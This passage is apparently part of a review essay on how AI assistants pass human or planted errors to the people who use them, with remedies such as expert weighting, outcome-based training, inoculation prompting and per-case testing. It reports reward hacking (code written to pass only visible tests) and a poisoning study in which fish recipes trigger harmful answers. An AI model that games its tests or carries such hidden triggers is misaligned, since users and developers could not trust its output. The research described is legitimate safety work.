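Planted errors are also much more common than most real ones. The advice was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms, 2 of 8 chest X-rays and 3 of the 6 respiratory patients for whom clinicians saw a model's predictions. People who see wrong advice that often may become suspicious, so they might follow a rare error even more readily. But a doctor treating a real patient has more at stake than one answering an online survey, and may check the advice more carefully. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need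 to train a model on a mistake experts really make, confirm the right answers from a source other than experts, and compare novices' decisions with and without the model's advice.

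## What stays with novices after the assistant is removed

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) come closest to tracing an error from people into a model and then into other people. They trained a neural network on a mistake that people actually make when judging faces, using a task where they knew every right answer. They then measured how the network changed its users' own judgment. All the participants came from the same online pool, so the experiment did not compare experts with novices.

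### A small bias that grew in training

Fifty people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second per array, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The faces were computer blends of a sad and a happy expression, which let the researchers calculate the right answer. Half of the arrays were more sad, but participants judged 53% of all arrays to be sad. This bias was strongest at the start, when they judged 57% to be sad, and had mostly faded later, when the figure was 52%.

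A network trained on these 5,000 answers classified 65% of new arrays as sad. Glickman and Sharot trained the same network on other sets of labels to find out why the bias had grown. In the table, bias is the share of "sad" answers minus 50%.

| Training labels | Accuracy of the labels | Bias of the labels | Accuracy of the network | Bias of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 points | 96% | 1 point |
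| Correct answers with 3% switched to "sad" | 97% | 3 points | 94% | 3 points |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 66% | 15 points |
| Random answers, 53% of them "sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50% | 50 points |

A bias of 3 points stayed the same size when the other labels were correct, but grew to 50 points when they were random. Random labels can't be predicted from the faces, so the network does best by always guessing the more common label, as in the majority votes described earlier. When nearly all the labels are correct, the network can predict them from the faces, and leaning toward "sad" barely improves its predictions. People's answers were between these extremes. They depended on the faces, but were noisy enough that the network could predict them better by leaning toward "sad".

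The network was still slightly more accurate than the people it learned from. Judging from the figures, it classified 81% of the sad arrays correctly, compared with 66% for the people, but only 51% of the happy ones, compared with 60%. A developer who checked only the overall accuracy would have seen an improvement.

### How the network changed its users' judgment

Another 50 people first judged 150 arrays alone. They had a small bias at the start, but it soon disappeared, and overall they called 49.9% of the arrays sad. For each of the next 300 arrays, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and decided whether to change theirs. When the two answers differed, they changed theirs 33% of the time.

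Glickman and Sharot focused mainly on people's first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's answer for that array. The share of first answers that were "sad" rose from 50.7% in the first block of arrays to 61.4% in the last, and averaged 56.3% overall. People could not have copied these answers from the screen, so they had picked up some of the network's bias themselves. The bias they picked up was also larger than the one in the original data.

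The researchers repeated the procedure with people in place of the network. A new group saw 100 of the original answers and then judged ten arrays alone. They called 54.8% of them sad, about the same as the original participants. The next group, which saw this group's answers, did not become more biased. In one further version, the researchers told users that the network was a person, and in another, that the people were an AI.

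| Whose answers users saw | What the researchers called the source | Increase in "sad" first answers | Answers changed after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| The network's | A person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People's | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People's | A person | 0.9 points (not significant) | 11% |

The label affected whether people changed an answer after a disagreement much more than the answers themselves did, but the network's answers also taught people more bias than human answers did. A network is more consistent than a person, so its bias is easier to pick up.

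The same kind of learning can improve judgment. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving right, and saw answers from three simple programs written by the researchers. A program that overestimated by about 25 points raised people's own bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. A program that was always correct reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People again gave these answers before seeing the program's. The two programs influenced people about equally, but people believed that the accurate one had influenced them more. Someone who has picked up an error from an assistant may therefore not suspect it.

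In the face and dot experiments, the AI kept giving answers between people's judgments, so they may have been partly anticipating its next answer. Glickman and Sharot say it is an open question how long the bias lasts. An experiment with the image generator Stable Diffusion did compare judgments before and after exposure. When asked for a financial manager, the generator produced white men 85% of the time. 100 people picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32% of trials before seeing its images and 38% afterward. The share did not rise in a group that saw abstract patterns instead. However, the individual trials had no right answer, and the second test came immediately after the images.

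### Errors that remained after the advice stopped

Other experiments tested bias transmission more directly by turning the assistant off. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) invented a disease called Lindsay Syndrome and had people diagnose it from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and for the other half the colors were reversed. The description below uses the first version. Everyone learned and practiced the correct rule before starting.

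Some participants then received advice from a simulated AI. It was right about every kind of sample except those with 40% dark and 60% light cells, which it always called positive although they were negative. The advice was correct for at least the first several samples, so that people had some reason to trust it. Nobody received feedback on their answers.

In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 86 first- and third-year medical students. Half received advice on the first 60 samples, and then all the students judged 25 samples alone. The table shows errors on the 40/60 samples.

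| Participants | With advice | After the advice stopped | People who had not received advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 online volunteers (2023) | 35% | 18% | 5–6% |
| 197 online volunteers (2023) | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 86 medical students (2025) | 35% | 26% | 1% |

Between 45% and 87% of the increase in errors remained after the advice stopped, once the errors people made without advice were subtracted. The volunteers and students had already been taught the right rule, and people without advice rarely got these samples wrong.

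The error also spread to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never given advice on. Medical students who had used the AI put 76% of these samples in the category it had wrongly favored for the 40/60 samples, while students who hadn't used it put 39% there. Vicente and colleagues call this bias generalization. In the two online experiments, the figures were 58% versus 43% and 74% versus 53%.

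Noticing that the AI made mistakes was not enough to protect people. In the experiment with 197 volunteers, 81% said they had detected errors in the advice. Half of the volunteers had first done the task alone, which Vicente and Matute expected to protect them. Their error rate on the 40/60 samples was only 7% when they worked alone, but it rose to 37% when they received the advice, the same as for people who had the advice from the start.

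Individuals differed widely around these averages. In the group that still averaged errors in 33% of cases after the advice stopped, the standard deviation was 38 percentage points. Because error rates can only range from 0% to 100%, a spread this wide means that many volunteers made few errors or none, while others kept making the error most of the time.

### A lapse of attention or a new rule

Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People who had relied on the AI may have needed time to start paying attention again, or they may have learned a new rule from its advice. Inattentive people should also make mistakes on samples with 60% dark and 40% light cells, which are as close to an even split as the samples the AI misjudged. But after the advice stopped, volunteers in the two online experiments misjudged only 1% to 2% of those samples. Almost all their errors were in the direction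 of the AI's error, which favors the explanation that they had learned a rule.

What they learned may have been quite simple. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, point out that the AI's advice was equivalent to using the wrong cutoff. Suppose someone should answer "positive" when more than 50% of the cells are dark, but now does so when more than about 35% are. This person will:

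- call the 40/60 samples positive, as the AI did;
- call the evenly split samples positive too;
- make fewer slips on the 60/40 samples, which are now further from the cutoff;
- make a few more on samples with 30% dark cells, which are now closer to it.

The online experiments fit this pattern. After the advice stopped, the volunteers who had received it misjudged 2% and 5% of the samples with 30% dark cells, which the AI had always judged correctly. People who had never received advice misjudged almost none of these samples. The volunteers who had received advice also made slightly fewer errors on the 60/40 samples than people without advice.

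On all samples other than the 40/60 and evenly split ones, the medical students who had used the AI had an error rate of about 0% after it was removed, compared with 2% for those who had not. Vicente and colleagues see this as a modest gain in skill from the AI's correct advice. But a wrong cutoff could produce the same difference in error rates on some samples without any improvement in skill. The difference is also very small. The students without advice gave 645 answers on these samples, so 2% is about 13 errors, which a few careless students could have made.

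Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also criticize the 2025 study for treating every answer as statistically independent even though each student gave many. This makes the results look more certain than they are. The problem is serious for the small gain but less serious for the difference between 26% and 1%, because the 2023 experiments analyzed each person's total and also found that the error persisted.

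It is uncertain how well these results apply to real medicine. In Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, Joseph Kvedar, a dermatologist at Harvard, said that the 2023 study had limited implications for physicians because it did not involve medical professionals or approved software. Keith Dreyer of the American College of Radiology's Data Science Institute said the study's premise did not match medical imaging. The later study used medical students, but the task, counting colored cells, still required no medical knowledge and was much simpler than diagnosing a patient. Vicente and colleagues argue that an AI's errors could influence people more in a harder task, where they are less sure of their own answers. But a real diagnosis depends on many signs, so people could find it harder to infer an assistant's wrong cutoff from its advice.

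### Skills that stayed with customer-support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) provides the best workplace evidence that novices can learn experts' skills from an assistant. It studied 5,172 customer support agents who answered small businesses' questions about a large company's software. Starting mainly in late 2020, some of the agents received an assistant built on GPT-3, an early language model, which suggested replies and linked to technical documents. The agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions.

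The assistant learned from records of earlier conversations. Its developers labeled these with results, such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took, and gave more weight to the conversations of top performers. Further training favored replies that were empathetic and pointed to the right documents. The assistant therefore learned to imitate selected experts, with some correction based on outcomes. When it had too few examples of a topic, it made no suggestion.

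The assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. The increase was 36% for the least skilled fifth of agents, but there was no significant effect for the most skilled fifth. New agents gained the most. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

Conversation time fell most for moderately rare problems, by 14%, compared with about 10% for the most common ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that agents already knew how to handle common problems, while the assistant had enough examples of the less common ones to help. This transfer is useful because a novice might otherwise wait months to see such a problem.

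Sometimes the assistant stopped working for a few minutes or hours, so the researchers could see what agents did without it. During these outages, agents who had used the assistant still finished conversations about 15% to 25% faster than before they first got it. The improvement was small in outages one month after they started using the assistant and larger after three months. It appeared in agents who had followed many suggestions from the beginning but not in those who had often ignored them. One would expect this pattern if the agents had learned from the suggestions.

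The evidence from outages is limited because outages were rare, which makes the estimates imprecise, and the conversations during them may have differed from others. The researchers also had no record of whether agents solved the problem in each conversation, so they could measure only how long each conversation took. Agents had become faster even without the assistant, but their answers may not have improved.

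The agents' English also became clearer and more like a native speaker's, especially in the Philippines. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how similar the messages of low- and high-skill agents were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. With the assistant, the similarity rose from 0.55 to 0.61. A high-skill agent's own messages from before and after the assistant arrived had a similarity of 0.67. Low-skill agents changed their messages more than high-skill agents did, which suggests that they were moving toward the high-skill agents' style. But these messages include suggestions that agents had accepted, so the figures don't show how the agents would write if the assistant were removed.

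Better performance with an assistant doesn't always lead to learning. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which Bastani and colleagues gave some high-school students one of two GPT-based assistants while they practiced mathematics. Both assistants greatly improved practice scores. On an exam without help a few minutes later, students who had used the unrestricted assistant did worse than students who had never had one, but this result was not robust when the researchers allowed for the small number of classrooms. Students who had used the other assistant, which was designed as a tutor, showed no detectable difference from those who had never had one. Customer-support agents may have learned more than these students because they saw how customers responded to each suggestion and did the same kind of work for months.

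### Could the customer-support study reveal a hidden error?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured speed, the share of problems solved, customer satisfaction and how often customers asked for a manager. These measures don't compare an agent's answers with the experts', so they could reveal an error that the best agents share, but only if the customer notices the problem soon enough.

Suppose the top agents all recommend a quick way of entering a payroll tax that the software accepts but the law does not. The customer thanks the agent, gives a high rating and receives a penalty notice nine months later. Every measure in the study would count this conversation as a success. The assistant's training would also favor the error, because the conversation was short and seemed to solve the problem. (This example is invented, but payroll and taxes were among the agents' most common topics.)

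Averages could hide an error that customers do notice. The share of problems solved rose by an estimated 1.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. If the assistant had spread an error that spoiled one conversation in 200, the half-point loss would have been too small to detect.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, measured whether customers came back within three days. The assistant made the least skilled fifth of agents about 12% faster at responding, and their customers were no more likely to return. This is evidence that the less skilled agents were not saving time by giving answers that soon failed. The most skilled fifth became about 9% slower, and the share of their customers who returned within ten minutes rose by about 3.5 percentage points. In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the most skilled agents also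 solved a slightly smaller share of problems with the assistant, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. However, three days is too short to reveal some errors, such as a mistake in a tax return.

These studies therefore provide good evidence that novices gained useful skills, but little evidence about whether they also picked up the experts' hidden errors. Both could have happened, as in the 1,000-case example. To check, researchers could find topics where specialists, such as those in tax law, disagree with the top agents, and follow the customers involved for a year.

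### Feedback and the passage of time

Participants in the bias transmission experiments got no feedback on their answers, so their only reason to abandon the wrong cutoff was the rule they had learned at the start. An error from an assistant should be more likely to persist in jobs that provide little feedback. An emergency doctor may never hear what happened to a patient, while a customer-support agent gets some feedback from every customer. An error should also be more likely to persist if experts share it, because a novice who asks a senior colleague will hear the same thing again.

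One experiment gives indirect evidence that feedback affects what people retain after AI support is removed. Cabitza and Vicente (2026) had medical students diagnose simulated cases with AI support, and some of the cases depended on a criterion hidden from the students. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalyzed the results for the 221 students who had used the AI. On later cases without AI, students who had received feedback on every answer were right 56% of the time, compared with 48% for those who had received only advice and 46% for those who had also seen the AI's confidence.

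This study tested whether students learned something useful from an AI, not whether they unlearned an error. Even its evidence of learning is ambiguous. The right answer to every one of these cases was "positive", so students could have scored higher just by saying "positive" more often. The researchers also assigned students to groups by birth month instead of at random.

In the transmission experiments, participants used the simulated AI for 40 or 60 samples and then went straight on to the unaided ones. The error might have faded by the next day. But people may use a real assistant for months or years, and the bias in the face experiment was still growing when it ended. Vicente and colleagues recommend testing people again after a break.

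AI can change people's beliefs for longer than this. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe an experiment by Corbett and Tangen with 375 people who held strong misconceptions about psychology. Some discussed their misconception with an AI that tried to correct it, some read a textbook correction, and others talked with an AI about a neutral topic. Immediately afterward, the corrective conversation had reduced belief in the misconception the most. Two months later, people who had received either correction still believed it less than those who had the neutral conversation. The AI in this experiment was teaching the truth. A false explanation might last equally well, but an argued conversation is very different from a label on a picture, and people are more likely to encounter evidence against a false belief.

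The transmission experiments also used errors the researchers had planted. The simulated AI was wrong on a quarter of the samples in the experiment with 197 volunteers and on a sixth in the others. The errors were always on the same kind of sample, so people had many chances to pick up the pattern. With a rare error, a novice might see one example a year, and could follow the bad advice every time without learning a rule from it. Common errors are therefore most likely to last after the assistant is gone, and rare ones may do harm mainly while people are using it.

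### How users' errors could return to the training data

Developers often train new models on what people do and write, and many of those people now use AI. If novices pick up an assistant's error and their work becomes training data, the next assistant may learn the error from them. The novices may also later become the experts whose decisions developers want to copy. Helena Matute told Scientific American that she was very worried about starting such a loop, because it would be hard to escape.

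Someone can also add an assistant's error to the training data without believing it. Companies often have people check AI-suggested labels, which is faster than labeling everything by hand. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) warns that wrong suggestions that reviewers accept become part of the next model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which reviewers corrected wrong suggestions less often when doing so took more effort.

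Experiments have shown the separate steps of the loop, but a full test would need at least one more step. Glickman and Sharot trained a network on people's answers and showed that it changed other people's judgment, but they did not train a second network on those users' answers. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), a commentary, argues that biased outputs influence decisions, which then flow back into training data, but its main text supports this by combining studies of the individual steps.

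A rough calculation shows when an error would grow. Let $b$ be the bias in people's answers, $A$ the factor by which training amplifies it, and $c$ the share of the model's bias that users pick up. After one full turn, the bias in users' answers is

$$b' = A\,c\,b.$$

The bias grows if $Ac$ is greater than 1 and shrinks if it is less than 1. In the face experiment, training turned a bias of 3.1 points into 15.3, so $A$ was about 5. Users picked up 6.4 of those points, so $c$ was about 0.42. $Ac$ was therefore about 2.1, so the bias would roughly double on each turn until it approached its maximum.

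But $A$ and $c$ both vary. With nearly correct labels, $A$ was about 1, so the bias would fall by more than half on each turn. In the moving-dots experiment, users picked up only 8% of the program's bias, or 20% in a follow-up where they saw no other program. Even with an $A$ of 5, $Ac$ would then be between 0.4 and 1, so the bias would shrink or at most stay about the same.

Data from people who haven't used the model also slow the loop. Suppose a quarter of the labels for each new network came from users of the previous one, and the rest came from people with the original bias of 3.1 points. With the numbers from the face experiment, users' bias would rise from 6.4 points to about 10 and then stop. If more than about half of the labels came from users, the bias would keep growing.

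The customer-support company already had a loop of this kind, because it kept training the assistant on its top agents' conversations. Those agents followed more of the assistant's suggestions over time, even though the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that this could leave later versions with fewer original solutions to learn from. They found no sign of a decline during their study. Agents who started later, with a more recent version, gained about as much in their first month as agents who had started earlier. However, that comparison covers a short period and would not detect an error that the company's measures miss.

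*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked for signs of the loop outside the laboratory by comparing language models' forecasting errors with those of human forecasters across categories of questions. The models' pattern of bias closely matched that of people forecasting before ChatGPT was released, with a correlation of 0.87, which suggests that the models had learned it from human writing. After the release, the correlation fell to –0.28, although it would be expected to stay strong or rise if forecasters were picking up biases from the models. The kinds of questions may have changed over the same period, so the result doesn't rule out that some forecasters were influenced, but it doesn't support the idea that models were already making human forecasters more like them.

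## Remedies and their measured effects

Developers can address expert errors when they collect data, train the model or test it, and users can guard against them when they read the advice. Each remedy works on only some kinds of error.

| Stage | Remedy | Random errors | Shared errors | Errors added by copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Recruit experts whose mistakes differ | Removes most | Removes those that enough of the experts avoid | No effect |
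| Data | Trust experts more if they agree with the others | Reduces | No effect, or makes them worse | No effect |
| Training | Reward results that someone can check | Removes most | Removes those the model sometimes avoids by itself | Removes many, but may add loopholes |
| Training | Ask experts about situations the model gets into (DAgger) | Little effect | No effect | Reduces compounding errors |
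| Training | Remove claims the model doesn't know | No effect | No effect | Reduces made-up facts |
| Training | Request a known flaw (inoculation prompting) | No effect | Reduces those the developers know about | Reduces known shortcuts |
| Testing | Compare with independent answers for each kind of case | Finds | Finds | Finds |
| Use | Warn users that the assistant makes mistakes | Users follow somewhat less wrong advice | Same | Same |

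### Choosing experts and judging their reliability

Averaging the judgments of a few experts who make different mistakes can be as accurate as averaging those of many experts who make the same ones. The ratings of the 29 psychologists who assessed patients for psychosis had an average correlation of about .63 with each other, and the average of all their ratings had a validity of .35. By the same formula, the average of ratings from two psychologists of typical accuracy would have reached .35 if the correlation between their ratings had been .3.

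Developers could look in different schools, countries or professions for people who don't make the same error, though this fails if the error is common everywhere. Most London medical schools had a worse record on admissions than St George's, so adding their selectors' choices would not have removed the bias. Having experts discuss their disagreements, as the retina specialists did, also helps.

Another approach is to estimate how good each demonstrator is. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, describe a method called IRLEED. It belongs to *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works out what goal the demonstrators seem to be pursuing and then trains a model to pursue it. For a single decision, IRLEED assumes that demonstrator $i$ chooses action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability

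$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta_i\,[\,r(s,a) + \epsilon_i(s,a)\,]\big).$$

Here $r$ is the true value of the action, $\epsilon_i$ is the demonstrator's bias and $\beta_i$ is the demonstrator's consistency. The method estimates all three from the demonstrations, and the model then acts on $r$ alone.

IRLEED can work very well. Beliaev and Pedarsani tested it in a simulated moon landing, using inconsistent and biased demonstrators whose average score was 46% of the best demonstrator's. IRLEED reached 128% of the best demonstrator's score, while a standard method that treated all demonstrators alike reached 68%. In the video game Qbert, they added games by human players, recorded with different colors and timing, to demonstrations from a trained program. This raised IRLEED's score from 8,049 to 9,336 and the standard method's only from 8,092 to 8,182.

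IRLEED can't identify a bias that all the demonstrators share, because their behavior reveals only the sum $r + \epsilon_i$. For any quantity $c$,

$$r + \epsilon_i = (r + c) + (\epsilon_i - c),$$

so the demonstrations fit equally well if $c$ is part of the true value. The practical version of IRLEED prefers small biases. If the demonstrators are equally consistent, the estimate with the smallest biases is roughly

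$$\hat r = r + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\epsilon_i,$$

which is the true value plus the average bias of the $N$ demonstrators. In one of their tests, Beliaev and Pedarsani drew the biases independently from a distribution centered on zero, so they tended to cancel. A bias that everyone has would remain in full. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to recover the true values.

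Simpler methods that score experts by their agreement with the majority can do worse than no remedy at all. If ten experts each decide 1,000 cases, and seven share a misconception that makes them wrong on the same 80, these methods give the other three lower scores even though they got every case right.

| | Agreement with the majority | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seven experts with the misconception | 100% | 92% |
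| Three experts without it | 92% | 100% |

A developer who kept only the experts rated most reliable would discard the three who were right. Scoring all ten on 100 random cases with independently confirmed answers would include about eight cases of the kind the misconception affects, enough to reverse the ranking. If all ten experts had the misconception, those 100 cases would reveal it, but no weighting of the experts would remove it.

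### Learning from results

AlphaGo Zero is the classic example of a model that did better without human demonstrations. Earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned to predict expert moves in the board game Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned only from games against itself.

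For each position, AlphaGo Zero's neural network gives a probability to every move, $p$, and predicts who will win, $v$. The program then uses the network to explore possible continuations, 1,600 of them per move in the main experiment. This search produces a new set of move probabilities, $\pi$, which usually favor stronger moves than the network does. After the game, training adjusts the network's settings $\theta$ to reduce

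$$(z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a win and –1 for a loss, and the last term discourages extreme settings. The middle term has the same form as behavior cloning, but the demonstrator is the program's own search, which improves as the network does. The rules of Go determine $z$, so no expert's opinion enters.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network like AlphaGo Zero's to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's network did and played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of training. Of the two driving networks, too, the one that predicted experts better performed worse.

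A longer, 40-day run produced a version that beat AlphaGo Master, a similar program that did use human data, by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard human opening sequences and later favored previously unknown variations. Without human examples, however, it was late to master "ladders", a simple way of capturing stones that human beginners learn early.

Go is unusually suited to this method because a computer can play millions of games and always determine who won. Mathematics and programming are the closest equivalents for language models. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero without any demonstrations after pretraining. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that the model was rewarded for correct answers and for following a set format. R1-Zero became good at reasoning, but its answers were hard to read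 and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the company therefore began the next version's training with thousands of readable examples. Readability matters to novices, so in this case people's demonstrations added something that checking the answers could not.

Even correct demonstrations can do harm. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) compared ways of training a model to write programs along with proofs that they work. Imitating the reference proofs made the model worse than it was before training, because a finished proof doesn't show what to try when an attempt is failing. Learning from a program that checks proofs worked much better.

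When the demonstrations are good, reinforcement learning may add little. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) raised a model's score on the hard part of a benchmark from 0.311 to 0.785 by training it on 1,200 correct demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then added only 0.22 percentage points on familiar kinds of problem (95% confidence interval –0.06 to 0.51) and 0.33 on unfamiliar ones (0.02 to 0.68). Most of the remaining errors were systematic, meaning the model gave the same wrong answer on every attempt.

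Sagtani and Garg think this is probably why the rewards helped so little. Their method has the model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails in the same way, none is above average and the model learns nothing. For a model that is right with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that $k$ attempts include both right and wrong answers is

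$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k.$$

| Chance of a right answer on each attempt | Chance that eight attempts are useful for learning |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 0% | 0% |

In the earlier example, 60 of 100 experts shared the same wrong answer and 40 were right. A model that draws from the full range of their answers would be right at least once in eight attempts 98% of the time, so rewarding correct answers could easily fix the error. If all 100 experts had been wrong, the model might never produce the right answer, leaving nothing to reward.

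Rewarding partial progress is one way around this. In the experiment with provably correct code, a pass-or-fail reward gave a score of 71.0% on writing programs, while a reward that also counted how many parts of the proof succeeded gave 93.5%. The scores were much closer on repairing existing code annotations, at 75.2% and 76.7%, presumably because fewer groups of attempts failed completely.

Developers can also train models on results as well as demonstrations. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis designed an agent that follows the expert's example until its own results are better, then relies on its own experience. It scored up to 130% higher than a standard method without an expert, so even an imperfect expert was a useful guide. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) rewards a language model both for correct answers and for writing that a second model can't distinguish from a human's. This should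 preserve more of what people do well, but could also preserve any human mistake that the correctness check doesn't cover.

Methods that check a model's output against results, such as software tests or patient outcomes, depend on how good the check is. Many patient outcomes go unrecorded. Even in programming, a model can earn a reward by writing code that passes the visible tests but fails on everything else, which is an error no expert demonstrated.

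### Asking for the flaw during training

*Inoculation prompting* is a way to train models on examples that contain both a skill and a known flaw. Developers leave the flawed answers unchanged but add a request for the flaw to each question. After training, they remove the request. Two groups published the idea in October 2025.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary training, the model learned both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model later answered in English, but still often in capitals.

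Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the flaw less surprising, so training changes the model less. In a simplified calculation, training on an answer raises its score in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that answer. This factor is 0.95 for a flawed answer with a probability of 5%, but only 0.10 if the instruction has already raised the probability to 90%.

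Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested the method on four more practical problems in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). In one, every training example was a program written to cheat by passing only the test shown. With two of the four requests they tried, the trained model still wrote correct programs more often than before training, because the flawed examples had also taught it useful things, such as how to follow instructions.

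In another test, Wichers and colleagues trained a model to rate restaurant reviews. In the training data, every review that mentioned the ambiance was positive and every other review was neutral or negative, so the model could use mentions of ambiance as a shortcut. They then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. Telling the model during training that reviews about ambiance have higher ratings restored most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut.

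The biggest limitation of inoculation for hidden errors is that developers must know about the flaw to request it, and if they do, they could often correct the examples instead. Inoculation is more useful when the flaw runs through most of the data and would be expensive to correct, as with thousands of old medical notes that combine sound reasoning with an outdated formula. None of these experiments used a real professional mistake.

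The wording of the request also matters. In a test on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Requests that strongly brought out the flaw before training usually worked best. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that requests meant to bring out harmful advice often failed to do so, perhaps because the models refused.

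Inoculation also doesn't erase the flaw. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) concludes that inoculation makes the behavior less common by default, but that prompts can still elicit it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that prompts resembling the training request could bring the bad behavior back, even when those prompts were harmless or asked for the opposite. A student who copies a question from an old textbook might therefore trigger the old mistake without asking for it.

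Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, reduced this problem by pairing a small number of examples without the flaw with a variety of ordinary prompts, while the rest of the examples kept the request for the flaw. The clean examples were 5% of the data, but the model saw them repeatedly, so they made up 25% of its training. In all six experiments, the flaw appeared less often than with standard inoculation when the prompts were unrelated to it, and on average the models kept more of the desired skill. Wrongly treating flawed examples as clean made the flaw noticeably more common, while the opposite mistake did little harm, so it is safer for developers to assume that a doubtful example contains the flaw.

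### Testing each kind of case

A model can do well on a general test and still do badly on one kind of case. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the 20% that involved fish were poisonous and the rest were normal. The model gave no harmful answers to standard questions unrelated to food. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful, so someone who asked that question only once would have had a 91% chance of seeing nothing wrong. When the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry, 4.3% were harmful. The poisonous recipes were planted maliciously, but general tests can also miss honest errors that are limited to one kind of case.

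Testers can avoid this by checking a fixed number of cases of each kind. Suppose an assistant always errs on a kind that makes up 8 in 1,000 cases. A random sample of 500 would include about four of them. If the testers instead took 50 cases from each of ten kinds, they would have the same amount of work and see 50 errors in a row. If they saw no errors in $n$ cases of some kind, they could be 95% confident that the error rate there was below

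$$1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

which is about 6% for 50 cases.

A test like this no longer gives the overall error rate directly, because it overrepresents rare cases. If $h_k$ is the share of real cases of kind $k$ and $e_k$ is the error rate on those cases, the overall rate is $\sum_k h_k e_k$. The individual rates $e_k$ are more useful than the overall rate to someone deciding when to rely on the assistant.

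The correct answers need to come from somewhere other than the experts, as before, and the testers have to decide which kinds of case to look at. Earlier sections suggest several places to start:

- topics where official advice has changed recently, such as kidney formulas
- cases where experts seldom learn what happened afterward
- groups of people whom the experts may have treated differently
- questions on which experts from different backgrounds disagree

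Testers can also change one detail and leave the rest alone, as Dubiński and colleagues did with the fishing trip. The more kinds of case they test, the more likely it is that at least one will look bad by chance. With 20 kinds and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the assistant is equally good at everything, so a suspicious result needs a second test on new cases.

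### Warning users

If developers miss an error, a warning might make users more careful. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in three experiments that used the invented disease from their earlier work. The simulated AI was again wrong on every sample of one kind, and participants later judged samples without the AI.

In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read neither. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 online volunteers, used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third also included people who had no AI advice. The table shows errors on the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

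| | Warned of errors | Not warned | No AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with advice | 13% | 29% | – |
| Experiment 1, after the advice stopped | 7% | 19% | – |
| Experiment 2, with advice | 17% | 30% | – |
| Experiment 2, after the advice stopped | 14% | 28% | – |
| Experiment 3, with advice | 32% | 35% | 4% |
| Experiment 3, after the advice stopped | 15% | 24% | 6% |

Students told that 80% of the recommendations were correct had error rates in between, of 20% and 13%, though the difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant.

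The third experiment is the least encouraging. The warning made no clear difference while people had the advice, and warned participants made eight times as many errors as people working without AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning still reduced bias transmission, because after the advice stopped, unwarned participants differed significantly from those who never had advice, while warned participants did not. But these two results don't establish that the warned and unwarned groups differed from each other, and the direct comparison between them was not significant.

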